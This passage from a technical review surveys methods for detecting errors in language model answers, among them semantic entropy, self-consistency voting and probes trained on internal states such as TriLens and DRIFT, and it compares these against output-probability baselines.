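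In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the baseline favoured the winning token in 67% to 82% of failures, and common tokens tended to have higher baselines. This resembles the head start in race models, but the average comes from final vectors, after the model has processed the questions, so it does not show where the candidates started. The winning token is also by definition the one with the highest logit, which favours tokens with a high baseline. The advantage of common words seldom decided the outcome. Removing the direction associated with word frequency from the final vector corrected the first token in 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size.

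Two other edits suggest that most failures come from weak support for the right answer, not from an unusually strong rival. Raising the final vector's component along the right token's direction to the level typical of the model's successes made that token win in 83% to 92% of failures. Setting the rival's component to the level typical of losing rivals helped in only 2.6% to 7.6%. The first edit requires knowing the right answer, and its success is partly expected because a token given a typical winner's support will usually win. In five newer Qwen models, the first edit worked in 47% of failures in the smallest and 85% in the largest.

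Correcting the first token produced a fully correct answer only 30% to 38% of the time, the same problem as in the Adam Levine example. A right answer that a lens could read in the middle layers also wasn't necessarily close to being chosen. When the researchers compared failures with similar final margins, raising the right token's support corrected those where the lens could read the answer 7 to 16 percentage points less often than those where it couldn't.

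An earlier version of the paper applied the final rescaling twice, the same mistake Rana corrected in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. That version concluded that raising the right token's support almost never worked in one Qwen model. In the corrected experiments, which also used different prompts, the edit worked in 91% of that model's failures.

The margin also depends on the prompt format. For each model, the researchers found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Copying the vector from the successful format into the later layers of the failing run made the correct token win in 56% to 89% of cases, while a vector from a different question did so in at most 12%. A model can therefore fail in a single run to give an answer that it would give under slightly different conditions, which is one reason to ask more than once.

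### Competition between meanings

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated answers as an error signal. The method samples several answers to a question and uses a language model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups rather than over wordings.

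In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the samples. The full version, which weights answers by their output probabilities, performs about the same. The table applies the simple version to invented answers to the question about Australia's capital, with five samples each.

| Sampled answers | Sizes of the groups | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
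| Three wordings of "Canberra", two of "Sydney" | 3, 2 | 1.61 | 0.67 |
| Five wordings of "Canberra" | 5 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Five different cities | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Five wordings of "Sydney" | 5 | 1.61 | 0 |

The semantic entropy of the first row is $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.67$. Entropy over wordings is the same in all four rows because no two samples are identical. Semantic entropy differs across the first three rows, but it is the same for the wrong answer in the last row as for the right answer in the second.

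Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and warned that it does not address errors a model makes consistently. It can also miss a rival answer by chance. An answer with a probability of 0.1 will be absent from ten samples about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

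The method remains a standard baseline. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) retested it on Falcon-7B-Instruct, an older model, and found AUROCs from 0.665 to 0.831 on five datasets. One weakness is how the method determines which answers match. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) took the small entailment models often used for this step and tested them on pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was only 0.29, although matching answers should score close to 1, so the method can count two wordings of the same answer as competing answers.

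General-purpose text encoders had the opposite problem, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact, which would hide real competition. Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on answers that another model had graded as right or wrong. It improved error prediction in 120 of 126 comparisons, and the best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, versus 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

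Better grouping cannot help when all the samples agree. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for each of these questions, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. Token-probability entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603 on these questions, but only 0.52 on all 790.

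Part of the uniformity comes from training. In Qwen3-14B, all ten samples formed a single group on 28.5% of questions after instruction tuning, but on only 1.0% before it. Liu traced the effect in another model family mainly to preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that raters prefer. The size of the effect varied widely between models, with a rate of 5.5% in an instruction-tuned Llama model and 1.0% in a Mistral model. The rate also depends on how one groups the answers. Grouping them by text embeddings raised the 40% figure to 79%.

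### Agreement among chains of reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, repeated samples can contain different reasoning and reach different answers. Self-consistency takes the most common answer. Suppose the right answer appears in 40% of samples, one wrong answer in 45% and other wrong answers in 15%. A single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote over very many samples almost always picks the wrong answer that appears in 45%.

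In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples per question lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose slightly (from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen) because the gains on the remaining questions were larger.

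Agreement among samples was a poor guide to whether the most common answer was right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, that answer was right 52.5% of the time, more often than at lower agreement. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time at that level of agreement, slightly less often than when fewer than half the samples agreed. The Qwen result is more informative because Llama is barely better than chance on these questions.

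Bahuguna then looked at the margin of the option letter at the end of each chain of reasoning in Qwen. Samples that contradicted the majority still ended with wide margins. Their median was at least 20.4, which means odds of more than 700 million to one in favor of the chosen letter over the nearest other option. Bahuguna had set the thresholds for this test in advance and ran it on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

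The reasoning had probably already determined the answer, and the last step only copied it. In that case, the competition between answers lies in which chain the model writes, and the output probabilities at the answer show almost none of it. Averaging entropy over the whole chain doesn't recover it either, because the answer is only one token in a chain that averages about 602, so the result mostly measures how predictable the prose is.

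Across all questions, the margin exceeded 10 in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But among samples for the same question, the difference disappeared (-1.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero). The margin can thus help identify hard questions, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting answers is correct. This result comes from one small model. Bahuguna also cites experiments by Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut chains of reasoning short and had the model complete them again. Correct chains led back to their original answer more often than incorrect ones, so the stability of the reasoning may help indicate whether an answer is correct when the final token does not.

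Stronger models give conflicting answers less often when sampled repeatedly, but the remaining disagreement can help correct errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 92% to 97% of questions from the US law school admission test, compared with 35% to 45% for small models. The paper describes the leading models' errors as deterministic because all five samples repeated the few remaining errors on one test. On a larger set of tests, though, voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, removing more than half of its errors, because other samples contained the right answer.

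### Errors without a visible rival

Confident errors are the hardest case for any detector that looks for competition. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for them on questions whose answers the model already knew, keeping only those it answered correctly in one greedy run and five random samples. They then put a harmless introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the new errors. They measured certainty by the first token's probability, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy.

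The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the Mistral models, 10% to 40% of the errors still counted as certain. Instruction tuning again made the errors more confident. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned model, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

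An answer with a probability of 0.5 can still have a strong rival, so not all of these errors lacked competition. Some high-confidence errors are also unavoidable, because even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities will be wrong on 5% of the answers to which it gives 0.95. To show that their cases were not random, Simhi and colleagues compared them with those from a second introduction, in which a weaker student named Bob answers questions. For the Mistral base model on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both, compared with 5% for random selections of errors. The same questions thus tend to cause confident errors. However, the second introduction is less natural, because a model playing a weak student may answer wrongly on purpose.

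In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the greedy answer. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

| Signal | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
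| Output probability | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, since samples that agree in meaning have no semantic entropy. The fall in the second row is more informative. Samples can agree in meaning even when individual tokens have low probabilities, so those probabilities could still have signalled the errors, but they evidently gave little warning either.

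Stronger models also make these errors. Bahuguna summarises work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Sixty percent of their errors stayed largely the same when the researchers changed the question but not its meaning.

When a model gives an answer a probability of 0.95, no rival can have more than 0.05, so the log-probability margin is at least $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ whether the answer is right or wrong. Earlier layers could still reveal the error if a rival was strong there and then lost support. The experiment by Simhi and colleagues shows that the model could give the right answer under another prompt, but not that this answer gained any support in the run that failed. If no rival gained support in any layer, detecting the error requires some other kind of evidence.

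When a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, a second model can sometimes supply a rival. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Other models' errors overlap more. In the work that Bahuguna summarises, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option on GPQA, and that each model's samples mostly agreed on it. There were only 12 such questions, so the overlap could be chance.

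## Error detectors trained on internal states

Sometimes a model makes an error and no rival answer appears in the output or in repeated samples, but its internal vectors may still contain a sign of the error. A detector can learn to use that sign without anyone knowing in advance what it is, so a high AUROC alone is not evidence of competition between candidate answers.

### Building a detector

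Ha and Vo (2025) followed a typical procedure in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B answer questions from six datasets and graded each answer against a reference. They then ran each question and its answer through the model again and saved the vector of 4,096 numbers at the answer's last token, about halfway up the network. They used some of the answers to train a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, to predict the grade from the vector, and measured its AUROC on the rest.

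Several choices in this procedure affect the result. Automatic grading makes mistakes. For example, Ha and Vo scored short answers by word overlap, which would penalise "100 hectares" if the reference were "100 ha". A detector may also have far more inputs than training examples. The largest version of DRIFT, a detector discussed below, uses 49,164 numbers per answer, but on some datasets it had only about 400 answers to learn from. This makes it easy for a classifier to fit chance patterns in the training set. And if the same question appears in both the training and the test set, the detector can score higher by recognising it.

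### From SAPLMA to ICR Probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced the best-known early detector, SAPLMA, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. It is a small neural network that estimates whether a statement is true from the language model's vector at the end of the statement. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. Success at this task is not evidence of competition between candidate answers, because a model can read a false statement without comparing it with an alternative. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied the same kind of network to altered versions of such statements and concluded that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

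*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) changed the detector's training labels to mark whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. The trained detector, a logistic regression on an internal vector, replaces repeated sampling and can run even before the model starts to answer. The method is clearly linked to competition, because sampled answers with different meanings are competing candidates. Like semantic entropy itself, it misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, because the training labels mark those questions as low entropy.

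Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, measured how each layer changes the residual stream. For every token, they compared two distributions over the 20 tokens that receive the most attention. One is the attention, averaged over heads. The other shows how strongly the layer's update points towards each of those tokens' vectors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two is 0 if they match and grows as they differ. For example, if attention splits 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the update splits 0.2 to 0.8, the JSD is 0.19 in natural-log units. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low JSD as a sign that the layer mainly passes on information from the context, and a high JSD as a sign that the MLP adds stored knowledge. They averaged the JSD over tokens to get one number per layer, then used a small neural network to turn these numbers into an error score.

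An ablation suggests that most of the score's signal comes from how evenly the update spreads over the tokens, rather than from a mismatch with attention that would reflect a conflict between context and memory. The ablation replaced the attention distribution with a uniform one, so that the score measured only the spread of the update. The average AUROC for Gemma 2 9B fell only from 0.82 to 0.78.

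ICR Probe averaged 0.79 across three models and four datasets, compared with 0.76 for SAPLMA and 0.69 for the semantic entropy probes. Semantic entropy computed from samples averaged 0.74 and beat the probes trained to predict it in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### TriLens

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea, close to competition, that attention and the MLPs may favour different continuations or settle at different rates before an error. At every layer, it applies the logit lens to the attention output $a_\ell$, the MLP output $m_\ell$ and the residual stream $h_\ell$, and keeps only the entropy of each resulting distribution over the whole vocabulary. A small neural network learns to predict errors from these $3L$ numbers, where $L$ is the number of layers, which makes 84 for Qwen2.5 7B and 126 for Gemma 2 9B. The readings of $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$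 show what each component's output would favour by itself, not what the model would predict at that layer.

The team trained a separate detector for each model and dataset, using 10,000 examples from each of four datasets, half with wrong answers. The datasets were TriviaQA; HaluEval, which contains deliberately false answers generated with ChatGPT; SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension; and HotpotQA, which requires several facts per question. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four datasets.

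| Detector | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (output) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Length-normalised entropy (output) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| SAPLMA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| ICR Probe | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| TriLens | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

TriLens beat ICR Probe in all 12 combinations, by 12.1 points (0.121) on average. Only SAPLMA on TriviaQA with Qwen did better than TriLens.

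The comparison with the output is less fair, because perplexity and length-normalised entropy are single untrained scores, while TriLens learned from about 8,000 labelled examples per dataset. These baselines also understate how much information about errors the output contains. One of TriLens's inputs is the entropy of the lens reading of the residual stream at the last layer, which is the same as the entropy of the model's output distribution. For Llama, this number alone had an AUROC of 0.86 on HotpotQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.79 and 0.74 for ICR Probe, which used every layer. The full TriLens detector reached 0.94 and 0.89, so the other readings did help. On HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, the most informative single layer was earlier in the network.

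All three kinds of entropy contributed. The residual-stream entropies alone gave an average of 0.87. Adding either the attention or the MLP entropies raised it to about 0.89 or 0.90, and using all three raised it to 0.91. Copying the residual-stream entropies three times to match the number of inputs did not produce the same gain.

The ablation most relevant to competition tested a measure of disagreement between attention and the MLP. Entropy can miss this disagreement because it does not depend on which tokens a distribution favours. Suppose that at some layer attention gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1. Both entropies are 0.33 whether the MLP gives the same probabilities or swaps them, but the JSD between the two distributions is 0 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. When Yang and colleagues added this JSD for every layer, the average AUROC rose by 0.001, and no combination gained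 more than 0.006.

So an explicit measure of opposing contributions added almost nothing once the detector had the entropies. It may still predict errors on its own, which the team did not test, and the entropies may already contain most of the same information. The JSD also covers the whole vocabulary, so differences between irrelevant words can hide a conflict between two answers. A measure restricted to the leading candidates might do better.

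The team also measured change across layers, using the JSD between each layer's reading and the final one. Alone, this measure scored 0.76 to 0.89, depending on the dataset, but adding it to TriLens changed the average by less than 0.001. The measure would rise if the leading answer changed late, but also if one answer slowly gained support without a rival.

### Supplied answers and the model's own errors

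The appendix to *TriLens* describes a single "teacher-forced" pass for each answer, in which the model reads a finished text and generates no tokens. For HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, Yang and colleagues used the right and wrong examples that come with the datasets, so the errors did not come from the tested model. They do not explain how they constructed the examples for HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

Reading a wrong answer supplied by a dataset differs from generating one. Suppose a model would answer "Canberra" with a probability of 0.9, but the dataset supplies "Sydney". The conflict between the model's knowledge and the supplied text may disturb the readings at later positions, and a detector can learn to recognise the disturbance. A model that would itself have answered "Sydney" might show no disturbance, although this is the error a user needs to catch. The gain of 12.1 points therefore applies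 to recognising wrong text, and TriLens may do much worse at predicting a model's own errors.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors, including their own, DRIFT. It is a logistic regression on the differences between vectors from four upper layers. With Llama 3.3 70B on HaluEval, DRIFT scored 0.96 on supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. A control that used only the wording of the right and wrong answers scored 0.98. However, the prompts contained both answers at once, which may have made the problem worse than it is in TriLens.

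DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached 0.91 with the same Llama model on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as a dataset of freely generated answers. The wording control reached 0.77, so part of the two detectors' success may also come from the text. Several established detectors, including semantic entropy probes, scored between 0.6 and 0.7.

A simpler version of DRIFT, which joins the vectors from upper layers without computing the differences between them, did as well as the full version on HaluBench across 12 models and better on TruthfulQA (0.72 against 0.67). The classifier evidently gained no information from the changes between layers beyond what was already in the vectors.

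### Attention divergence and dispersion across layers

Two other detectors from 2026 avoid the problem of supplied answers, because their developers graded answers that the models had written. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how narrowly each attention head focuses. If the head divides its attention over $T$ tokens with entropy $H$, its divergence from a uniform distribution is

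$$D = \ln T - H$$

Equal attention to four tokens gives a divergence of 0, while a split of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 gives 0.80. Van Dijk averaged the divergence over the tokens of the answer and trained a logistic regression on the averages for all heads. The AUROC in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters was 0.84 or 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA.

For Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, van Dijk's detector scored 0.78, compared with 0.55 for perplexity, 0.62 for maximum token entropy and 0.70 for semantic entropy. But the baseline figures come from an earlier paper by Bazarova and colleagues, who may have used different questions and prompts. An ordinary probe on internal vectors, also from another paper, scored slightly higher than attention divergence on TriviaQA (0.850 versus 0.835).

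The signal doesn't depend on a few specialised heads, since removing the 50 heads with the largest weights and retraining the classifier slightly improved the result. The signal also doesn't directly measure competition between answers, because attention is a distribution over tokens in the text. A head that attends equally to two passages has the same divergence whether the passages support one answer or two.

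Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measured how much a token's vector varies from layer to layer. Their first measure, the log-determinant of the covariance, reflects the volume over which the vectors spread. The second reflects only their directions. If $\hat h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ scaled to length 1, then

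$$c = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \hat h_\ell \right\rVert$$

$c$ is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 0.29 for two vectors at right angles. The third measure is the entropy of the output distribution at that token. A small transformer takes all three measures as input for every token of the answer, along with a compressed version of the vectors.

Across three models, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.764 for the strongest trained competitor and about 0.67 for untrained output entropy. In an ablation on Ministral 8B, the two dispersion measures alone gave 0.713, adding output entropy raised this to 0.763, and adding the compressed vectors raised it to 0.781.

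On TriviaQA, the output contributed even more. Dispersion alone reached an AUROC of 0.70, and adding output entropy raised this to 0.84. Untrained output entropy already reached 0.81. Srey and colleagues do not report a detector trained on output entropy alone, so it remains unclear how much dispersion adds to the output.

### Competition, uncertainty or a mixture

A measure of competition should rise when particular answers gain support against each other, not whenever the model's predictions or attention become more spread out. By this standard, only one of the detectors targets competition.

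| Detector | What it uses | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probes | Vectors, trained to predict the spread of sampled meanings | Competition in the output, indirectly |
| TriLens | Entropy of lens readings over the whole vocabulary | General uncertainty |
| Attention divergence | How narrowly heads focus on tokens | General uncertainty, if uncertainty makes attention diffuse |
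| ICR Probe | Spread of each update and its match with attention | Unknown mixture |
| Dispersion across layers | Variation of vectors, output entropy and the vectors themselves | Unknown mixture |
| SAPLMA and DRIFT | Whole vectors or their differences | Unknown mixture |

Accumulator models would suggest tracking the margin between the leading candidate answers from layer to layer, but none of these detectors does so. Whole internal-state vectors could contain that margin, but training a classifier on graded answers does not favor it over other clues, such as the topic of the question.

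### Error signals during written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a detector can run long before the final answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a logistic regression on 100 maths problems to predict whether a solution would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 other problems, using the internal state vector at the end of the solution. Agreement among five samples gave 0.82, and the log-probability of the solution gave 0.68. The regression's AUROC was lower for some other models, such as 0.74 for Qwen2.5 7B.

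After the first reasoning step, the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5 3B was already 0.79, although this estimate comes from 89 problems and has an uncertainty range of 0.63 to 0.84. A classifier given only the words of that step reached 0.59. In one example, the model calculated a farm's daily milk production correctly but multiplied it by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. The probe gave the finished solution an error score of 0.93, while the model rated its own confidence at 5 out of 5.

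Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect errors they do not express. The gap between the probe and the text classifier only weakly supports this, because the classifier relied on word frequencies and a more capable reader might find signs of error that it missed. The early signal may also reflect how hard the problem is, since the vector contains information about the problem that may not appear in the text of the first step.

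To control for difficulty, the team compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In Qwen2.5 3B, error scores were 0.55 standard deviations higher for wrong solutions. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed, so a large part of the 0.95 AUROC must come from differences between problems. In the 14B version, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54.

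The team then tried to use the signal to repair errors in the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5:

- Steering subtracted the probe's error direction from the vectors during generation. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points in the smaller model and 4 in the larger one, and the strongest setting cost the smaller model 6 points.
- Selection generated 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62% and 70% accuracy, while a majority vote gave 75% in both models. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for about nine problems in ten.
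- Revision asked the model to check its work. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only those known to be wrong raised it by 1.
- Patching mixed in vectors from a correct solution. An equal mixture reduced accuracy from 65% to 0% in the smaller model and from 33% to 7% in the larger one.

The failure of selection is the most informative result for error detection. The probe separates hard problems from easy ones much better than it separates right from wrong solutions to the same problem, a weakness that Bahuguna also found in output margins. Patching is harder to interpret, because a mixture of vectors from two different solutions may fit neither text. Subtracting the error direction in the patching experiment raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but judging by these percentages, the sample seems to have been about 15 problems, so the gain may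 be only two answers.

Yuan and colleagues describe the signal as diagnostic rather than causal. Their experiments support this for the direction the probe found. They did not identify or weaken a rival answer, so their results do not show whether weakening one would have repaired the reasoning.

### New datasets and new models

A detector that works on the dataset it learned from may fail on another. With Llama 2 7B, the random forest that Ha and Vo trained on SWAG, a test of common sense, had an AUROC of 0.78 on new SWAG questions but 0.52 on RACE, a reading test. The forest trained on TriviaQA transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.73 on SQuAD, compared with 0.80 for one trained on SQuAD. Adding output probabilities and entropy to the vectors usually improved transfer. In some cases where it didn't, the forest had given these few numbers too little weight among thousands of others.

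A detector's signal can even reverse when it is tested on a different dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, and tested it on HaluBench. The AUROC was 0.31, so right answers tended to get higher error scores than wrong ones. Training on more datasets does not reliably solve this. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two datasets and tested them on a third, with poor results for both its new method and an ordinary linear probe. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, found that training on two benchmarks in succession helped only in some cases. The reasoning probe was also specific to its subject, reaching 0.54 to 0.55 when trained on maths and tested on school science questions.

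TriLens transferred better to new datasets, averaging 0.85 compared with 0.74 for ICR Probe and 0.68 for SAPLMA. It may be less prone to memorising topics because it uses only a small set of entropies. But if the answers in all four datasets were supplied to the model rather than generated by it, the detector may have learned to recognise text to which the model assigns low probability. That ability would transfer between these datasets without helping to detect the model's own errors.

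The dispersion study tested whether detectors transfer to new datasets, using answers that the model had generated. For Ministral 8B, detectors trained on whole vectors fell to an average AUROC of 0.49 on new datasets, no better than guessing. Those trained on dispersion and output entropy fell to 0.61, and the complete detector fell to 0.59. Output entropy alone, which requires no training, averaged 0.64 on the same seven datasets, higher than any of these trained detectors.

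Detectors do not transfer between models either. *CHORD* (2026) moved three kinds of trained detector, including SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes, between three models whose vectors have the same length. The detectors worked well on the model they were trained on but did little better than chance on the others. This is unsurprising, because each model learns its own way of arranging information in the vector.

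A detector can judge one model's answers using the internal vectors of another model that reads them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) had an observer model read answers, including some from closed models, and trained a probe on the observer's vectors to detect claims that the source documents did not support. The probe's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.89. Averaged over the separate tasks, it was 0.86, which gives the probe no credit for recognizing that some tasks produce more errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had found nearly every detector close to chance on this dataset, but they used only 500 examples. The observer had no access to the candidate answers that competed inside the original model, so a probe can detect unsupported claims without measuring that competition.

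## Do internal signals add anything to output probabilities?

Few studies test whether an internal signal improves a classifier that already uses the output. Most reported gains are small, and their size depends heavily on how much of the output the baseline classifier uses.

### What each step discards

The model computes its output probabilities from the last layer's vector, so anyone who has that vector can calculate the margin, the entropy and every other score based on those probabilities. The vector therefore holds at least as much information as the output. Liang and colleagues extend this argument to four points where one can observe a model.

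| Observation point | What one sees there | What the next step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Component updates | What each attention head and MLP adds to the residual stream | Which component added what |
| Internal vector | The sum of those updates | The vector's length |
| Token probabilities | The model's readout of the vector | The wording of answers |
| Distribution over meanings | The probability of each distinct answer | |

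Each stage of the model's computation determines the next, so information can be lost along the way but not added. The step from the last vector to the token probabilities loses very little. The largest GPT-2 turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 probabilities, and Liang and colleagues note that the unembedding matrix generally preserves the rescaled vector, so it can usually be recovered from the full set of probabilities at full precision. If a detector that reads the last vector detects errors better than entropy does, it is probably using information that the full distribution contains but entropy leaves out. Many combinations of earlier vectors and later updates lead to the same final vector, so information about errors that is missing from the output has to come mainly from earlier layers.

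The information also has to be in a form that a detector can use. A logistic regression only adds up weighted inputs, so it can't calculate entropy from a vector, and supplying the entropy separately may help even though the vector determines it. Extra inputs can make a detector less accurate, because it has to learn from a limited number of examples which ones to ignore. Experiments on added value therefore measure what one kind of detector can extract, which may be much less than what the vector contains.

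The results given earlier for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA and MMLU come from a larger experiment by Liang and colleagues, which tested three models on those two datasets and PopQA, another set of factual questions. The table shows how much AUROC changed when they added internal vectors to token probabilities and the meanings of 20 sampled answers.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
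| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.024 | +0.036 | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | +0.004 | +0.006 | -0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +0.005 | +0.008 | +0.001 |

Only two of the nine gains exceed 0.01, and both come from the same model. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness spreads across the vector, but the instruction-tuned Llama gained little. When they added the component updates, where opposing contributions would show up, the AUROC changed by between -0.005 and +0.009.

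The internal vectors helped most with confident errors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But this model also had by far the largest gains overall, so the result may not carry over to other models.

Liang and colleagues also looked for information that the unembedding might leave out of the token scores. They split the last vector into a part that strongly affects the scores and a part that barely affects them. The second part predicted correctness well by itself, but a probe on the whole vector did hardly better than one on the first part, which suggests that the two parts carry mostly the same information about correctness.

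### A baseline that uses the whole output

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) builds a much broader output baseline and tests it on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its identifier in a public catalogue, such as CWE-79. An answer counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness isn't counted. The other task has about 1,750 multiple-choice questions.

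The baseline has five blocks of information:

- the answer itself, meaning the identifier or the chosen letter
- its surface form, such as its length
- its text
- output probabilities and repeated samples, which for multiple choice means six numbers, including the margins and entropy over the four letters and the agreement between samples
- the prompt

Li and colleagues combined the blocks by stacking. They trained a logistic regression on each of the five blocks to produce an error score, then trained another to combine the scores. The extended detector added a sixth score, from a logistic regression on the internal vector about 70% of the way through the network. Because each source supplies only one score, the thousands of numbers in the vector can't outweigh the handful of output measures, which was a problem in some of Ha and Vo's random forests.

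The table gives the AUROCs. The 95% intervals show how much the gain could vary with a different sample of questions.

| Task and model | Vector alone | Output baseline | Both | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 to 0.0028 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.0014 to 0.0075 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.0189 to 0.0389 |
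| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.0447 to 0.0751 |
| The same, with Llama's full response in the baseline | 0.7916 | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 0.0264 to 0.0515 |

Every interval lies above zero, so the vectors add something to the output probabilities. A gain of 0.0387 means about four more correctly ordered pairs in every 100.

Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 when the baseline included the whole reply instead of only the text of the chosen option. Llama usually explains its choice, in a median of 886 characters, so some of what the vector seemed to add was already available in the reply. Qwen usually returns just a letter, and its gain barely changed (0.0277).

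A weak baseline can make the gain from internal signals look far larger. When Li and colleagues removed output probabilities and repeated samples from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its score fell to 0.568, and the gain from adding the vector rose to 0.257, about nine times the gain over the full baseline. The resulting detector scored 0.825, which was worse than the detector that used the full baseline and the vector.

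Even the full baseline was slightly too weak. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, the six numbers from the probabilities and samples scored 0.8256 on their own, higher than the full baseline. The other four blocks scored between 0.49 and 0.58 and probably added mostly noise. The vector's gain is 0.0231 over those six numbers alone, compared with 0.0289 over the full baseline.

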